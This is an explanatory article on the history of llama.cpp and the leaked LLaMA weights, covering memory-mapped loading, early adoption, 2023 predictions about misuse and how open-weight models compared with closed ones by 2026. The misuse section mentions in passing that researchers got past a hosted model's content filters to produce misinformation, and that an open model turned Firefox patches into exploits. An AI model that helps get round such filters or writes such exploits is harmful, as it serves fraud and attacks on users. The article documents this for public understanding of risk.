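Until the end of March, llama.cpp copied the whole weights file into its own memory every time it started. Operating systems also keep recently read files in a file cache in spare memory, in case a program needs them again, so a computer could hold two copies of the weights. If there was not enough room for both, the system discarded the cached copy, and llama.cpp had to read the file from disk again the next time it started.

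Several contributors changed this with mmap, a function that makes a file's contents appear at an address in a program's memory. The program can then use the cached copy directly, and the system reads each part from disk when the program first accesses it. The larger gain came from not copying the data. Justine Tunney (2023), who worked on the change, recounted that a first attempt, which used mmap but still copied the data, cut loading time by only 18%.

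For that to work, the weights had to have the same layout on disk as in memory. The 7B model's weights were in a single file and already met this condition, so an anonymous contributor called Slaren could convert that model first. The larger models were still split across several files, so Tunney designed a new format that joined the pieces and a script that let users convert their existing files.

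Tunney reported that LLaMA now loaded 100 times faster with "half as much memory". The speed figure applies when the weights are still cached from an earlier run, since the first run after the computer is switched on still has to read them from disk. The memory figure is right in that memory now held one copy of the weights instead of two. But the system could always discard the cached copy when memory ran short, so the change did not halve the minimum memory a model needs to run well. llama.cpp's *Make loading weights 10-100x faster*, the description of the change, was more careful and predicted that users "may be able to" load models twice as large. It also listed the ability to run several copies of the program at once, which can share one set of weights.

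Some users went further and wrongly concluded that llama.cpp now read only the weights it needed for a given text, because the 30B model appeared to run in less than 6 gigabytes. On 3 April, Howard (2023), an AI researcher and teacher, pointed out that the model uses its full matrices for every token. The one exception is the table from which it looks up each token's vector, which accounts for less than 1% of the 30B model. At 4 bits per weight, 30 billion weights take up at least 15 gigabytes, and with llama.cpp's scales the file was about 20.

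As tanmaysachan explains in *mmap() and the confusion with LLaMa's sparsity*, the reading was low because the monitoring tool left out the file cache, which now held the weights. On a machine with less memory than the weights take up, the program would still run, but it would slow down drastically because it would have to keep rereading them from disk. On a Pi like Andreenko's, mmap would have kept the weights out of swap space, but they still would not have fit in memory.

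### Early growth

GitHub users can give a project a star, which bookmarks it and publicly signals approval. Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily newsletter about popular GitHub projects, counted 488 stars for llama.cpp on the day of its release. The count had grown almost tenfold by the following Monday.

| Date in 2023 | Stars for llama.cpp | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 488 | Changelog Nightly |
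| 13 March | 4,662 | Changelog Nightly |
| 16 March | 8,562 | Changelog Nightly |
| 17 March | 9,309 | Changelog Nightly |
| 26 March | 14,237 | Changelog Nightly |
| 5 April | about 19,000 | Tunney |

Programs built on llama.cpp also gained GitHub stars quickly. Dalai had 1,230 the day after its release, and alpaca.cpp went from 981 to 2,446 between 16 and 17 March. Changelog's *Bringing Whisper and LLaMA to the masses* (2023), an interview with Gerganov, said in its introduction that llama.cpp was gaining stars faster than the image generator Stable Diffusion had.

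GitHub stars measure attention better than use, and they are easy to inflate. On 13 March, llama.cpp gained 1,238 stars, while a list of identifiers for blockchain networks gained 8,710.

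## What people predicted in 2023 and what had happened by 2026

People made the best-known predictions about the leak in the first half of March 2023. Some expected a wave of fraud and propaganda, and others looked forward to free assistants and tutors on every computer. It is now easy to check the predictions about capability but much harder to check those about harm.

### Warnings about misuse

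gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that Jeffrey Ladish, who works on computer security and AI risk, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam" and phishing. The morning after he first ran llama.cpp, Willison listed romance scams, fake news and, most worrying, automated radicalization.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more concerned about abilities that nobody had found yet. Developers do not know everything their models can do, so Clark thought each widely distributed model meant "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous feature. CyberScoop also quoted Clark as saying that Meta could stand out from its rivals by giving more people access, which could start a "race to the bottom". Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, thought Meta's compromise had ended "in the worst place of all", with a model that was still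 fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that a wave of malicious use would come. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they wrote that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They thought such use was unlikely to have gone unreported, because the press had covered plenty of careless or lazy use, such as students cheating on homework, CNET publishing error-filled investment advice, and a university sending out a machine-written condolence message after a shooting.

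Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scheme, not writing the text. Some fraudsters deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. This argument is stronger against the fear of more mass email than against Ladish's fear of personalized messages. If fraudsters spend their time answering the people who reply, a model that can hold a conversation saves them that time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly conceded this, calling personalized conversation probably the biggest threat from language models. They proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse were still missing after a few months.

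### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023). They listed malware, phishing and financial fraud as known abuses of ChatGPT, a closed model. Their two examples for LLaMA were that people had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and that Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demo after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA.

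The senators had good reason to cite a case of fraud involving LLaMA if they knew of one, so the lack of an example supports Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for those three months. This evidence is weak because developers have no record of how people use a model on their own computers. Users could easily get unpleasant output from LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* described a chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega built on the 13B model for the chat service Discord. Users prompted the chatbot to write hate speech.

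The letter acknowledged that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a public model, and that open models keep a few large companies from dominating the field. Its main complaint was that Meta "should have known" the weights would spread. One of its nine questions was whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it from there. The letter was careless with a statistic about deepfakes, which are faked images and videos of real people. It said that 96% of pornographic deepfakes feature women, but according to the title of the article it cited, 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

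VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that critics saw the Senate's letter as a threat to open AI development. Zuckerberg declined to comment but restated Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported that the company was preparing to allow commercial use of LLaMA.

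### The safeguard Meta lost

The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This was true, but the leak didn't cause it, because Meta had never trained LLaMA to refuse anything. An approved researcher's copy would have written the same note.

Meta lost control over who had the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Willison called this "a thin layer of defence" that disappears once people run a model on their own hardware. It was thin because people could get around it, as Daniel Kang and others did in research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, when they bypassed a hosted model's content filters and made it write misinformation.

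CyberScoop described getting malware or bomb-making instructions out of LLaMA as "merely a question of fine-tuning", or further training. But LLaMA had no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Fine-tuning could make the model easier to instruct, as Alpaca showed, but a few hours of it would not have made a model that wrote poor code write good code.

### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, had become much better at hacking. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, describes an example in *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, its researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Because a published fix shows where the flaw is, GLM-5.3 could turn the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000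 each. The attacks would require only one click from the victim.

This is the kind of ability Clark worried about. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Defenders therefore had about half a year's warning, provided the companies with the closed models tested them and reported the results. GLM models of this generation are very large, so an attacker would more likely run one on rented servers than on a laptop.

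These tests do not measure how often criminals use locally run models. Measuring that would require tracing phishing messages and malware back to the model that wrote them, and the text usually doesn't show which model that was. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies that host models to publish audits of abuse, but nobody can audit the users of a program like llama.cpp, which can run without an internet connection. Ladish's prediction is therefore hard to assess even now, since an increase in AI-written phishing could come from hosted models, local ones or both.

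### The comparison with Stable Diffusion

Willison compared the moment to the August 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and run on their own computers. Programmers could also change how it worked, and Willison thought one resulting add-on, ControlNet, had put it ahead of its closed competitors, Midjourney and DALL-E.

Language models had been harder to run at home because they were bigger. Willison estimated that even if OpenAI had released GPT-3, running it would have taken several A100 processors costing more than $8,000 each. Dozens of open language models existed, but none was easy to run at home, good enough to be useful and open enough to modify. LLaMA and llama.cpp together came close to meeting all three conditions.

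Companies could not legally build products on LLaMA under its licence, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers had released their model for everyone to use. Willison therefore expected LLaMA to end up as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms, and thought other groups would race to release a fully open model.

The senators used the same comparison as a warning, because people had also used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of real people. The Decoder pointed to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By 2023 GPT-2 looked harmless next to LLaMA, but that alone does not show that the next model would be harmless too.

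### Presser's hopes

Shawn Presser was the most optimistic, predicting in the 6 March interview that the benefits would outweigh the harm "by at least 10 to 1", and perhaps by a hundred or a thousand to 1. Presser imagined a tutor for every child and an assistant that would phone the doctor or argue with the telephone company. The same assistant, Presser recognised, could phone elderly people all day and trick them out of their bank details, but Presser thought that bad actors mostly lack the talent and patience to use a language model well. Easier programs and better models have since reduced the talent and patience needed.

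*Runaway LLaMA* similarly argued that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done much more good than harm. It also observed that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. Meserole had noticed the same imbalance but took it as a failure of Meta's compromise, while DeepLearning.AI took it as a reason to let everyone have such models.

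Nobody can check the ten-to-one ratio without a common unit for tutoring and fraud. Presser's other, more precise forecast was that the research community would put the equivalent of ChatGPT on a laptop within two years, for people to use as they liked. Data from Epoch AI shows that this was about right, and if anything too cautious. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B, which needs about 17 gigabytes at llama.cpp's original 5 bits per weight. It had a rating of 1,286 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, a stronger model than the ChatGPT that Presser knew, had 1,275.

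### The Google memo

In early April 2023 a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May through the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They added that they did not agree with it, and neither did the other researchers they had asked.

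Much of Sernau's argument rests on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the cheap training method behind alpaca-lora. LoRA adds to a weight matrix *W* a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

In LLaMA 7B, a typical *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. A hobbyist could train such a correction for about $100 and share it separately from Meta's weights, and others could add their own to it. Google, by contrast, had to start again each time it trained a giant model. Sernau concluded that many people improving small models would overtake a few companies with large ones, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparably good.

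The memo's evidence came from tests of everyday conversation. People preferred Open Assistant, an open chat model, to ChatGPT in 48.3% of comparisons. According to the memo, people also couldn't tell Koala, a 13B model, from ChatGPT, but the figure behind that claim counts ties in Koala's favour, and ChatGPT still had a slight edge. Tests like these show that a small model can learn to sound like a good assistant, but they show much less about difficult work such as programming, where a weak answer fails outright.

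Sernau also dated llama.cpp to 18 March, eight days after its release, so the memo's timeline wrongly showed LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi before a MacBook. The memo is more useful for its report that the Pixel 6 phone had reached 5 tokens a second, 130 times as fast as Thite's first run.

Three years later, open models had not overtaken closed ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, described them as in "perpetual catch-up" (Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*). Epoch AI estimates the delay by asking how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now:

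| Published | What Epoch AI compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | about 4 months |
| September 2026 | Working out furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the change between the first two rows as a slight widening of the gap. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, most likely because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

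Customers also kept paying for closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), reported that Anthropic's were bringing in more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. This does not quite refute Sernau, whose prediction assumed free models of comparable quality. The article judged that the newest open models could do many of the same coding tasks, but customers have still paid a great deal for a lead of a few months.

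Sernau was more clearly wrong about size, because the open models closest to the frontier are now very large. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list.

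### What runs on a home computer

Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, and a MacBook Pro has at most 128. The delay for someone with an ordinary computer is therefore longer than the table shows.

Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, is that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 85% in August 2025. EXAONE is about the same size as LLaMA 33B, so nearly all of its improvement over that model came from better training. Epoch AI warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use because developers often optimize small models for particular benchmarks.

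*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives a newer measure of progress, but not of delay. It tracked the best model that fits on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro. That model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The score did double at that rate, but a score of 40 does not mean twice the intelligence of a 20. The latest model also fits only because someone reduced many of its weights to about 2 bits. If the score is for the original version, the laptop's copy is probably somewhat worse.

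Most people have less memory than that. *OpenJarvis* (2026) lists models of around 8 or 9 billion parameters as suitable for a $999 Mac Mini, while a $3,499 Mac Studio can run some with more than 100 billion.

Such models are good enough for many everyday requests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models could handle most queries, though questions in engineering and the sciences more often needed a frontier model. Local models beat cloud models in one comparison, but it used the best answer from more than 20 local models and the best from three cloud models, so a user with one local model would do worse.

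### Llama 2 and Meta's later course

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This time the public could download the weights, and most businesses could use them. Meta also released chat versions trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, disputed Meta's use of the term because the licence forbade some uses.

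The leak had given hobbyists a strong base model four and a half months earlier. Without it, they would still have had the open models that the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch and released on 28 March. Gerganov added support for them to ggml within three days, as Willison noted at the time. But Cerebras had followed DeepMind's recipe and trained on far less text than Meta, so LLaMA was the better starting point.

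llama.cpp made the leaked weights useful to people without a large graphics card. Someone else would probably have written a similar program before long, since the methods for 4-bit weights were already public. Gerganov's version came first, was easy to install and soon attracted contributors, and it worked equally well for models that nobody had leaked.

Meta's decision to keep releasing its models openly probably mattered most in the long run. The leaked weights would soon be out of date, and companies could not legally build on them. After Llama 2, Meta kept publishing stronger models, including Llama 3 in April 2024 and a 405-billion-parameter version that July. It is hard to tell from outside how far the leak pushed Meta in this direction. Sernau thought the leak had made Meta "the one clear winner", because volunteers were improving its model for free. Yet Meta had defended open research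 before it could have known of any such benefit, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to its commercial success.

Meta's last Llama models, Scout and Maverick, came out in April 2025. Scout, the smaller one, has 109 billion parameters and would take up about 68 gigabytes in llama.cpp's original 4-bit format, too much for most laptops. It uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster but does not reduce the memory it needs. Meta announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

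In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 152 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released the same month. By then, Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek were releasing the leading open-weight models.

### llama.cpp in 2026

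llama.cpp did not depend on Meta's models, so it outlasted them. On 20 February 2026, ggml.ai, the company Gerganov had founded around the project, joined Hugging Face. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, the library that most developers use to release language models. The two teams want new models to work in llama.cpp almost automatically, and they plan to make it easier for casual users to install. Until now such users have mostly relied on other programs built on ggml, including Ollama and LM Studio. For the same reason it is hard to say how many people use llama.cpp, since many of them may never have heard of it.

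Local models still have a problem that Presser ran into in the first week. In March 2026 Gerganov explained that when a local model does badly at programming, the cause is often the software around it, such as the code that formats the prompt. Different groups write the parts of this software, and he thought that what users saw was very probably "still broken in some subtle way".

Gerganov uses a local model almost every day. In June 2026 he described running Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model, on a Mac or a gaming graphics card to help maintain the ggml projects. He gives it "small mundane tasks" and said he would use it more if he spent less time reviewing other people's code.
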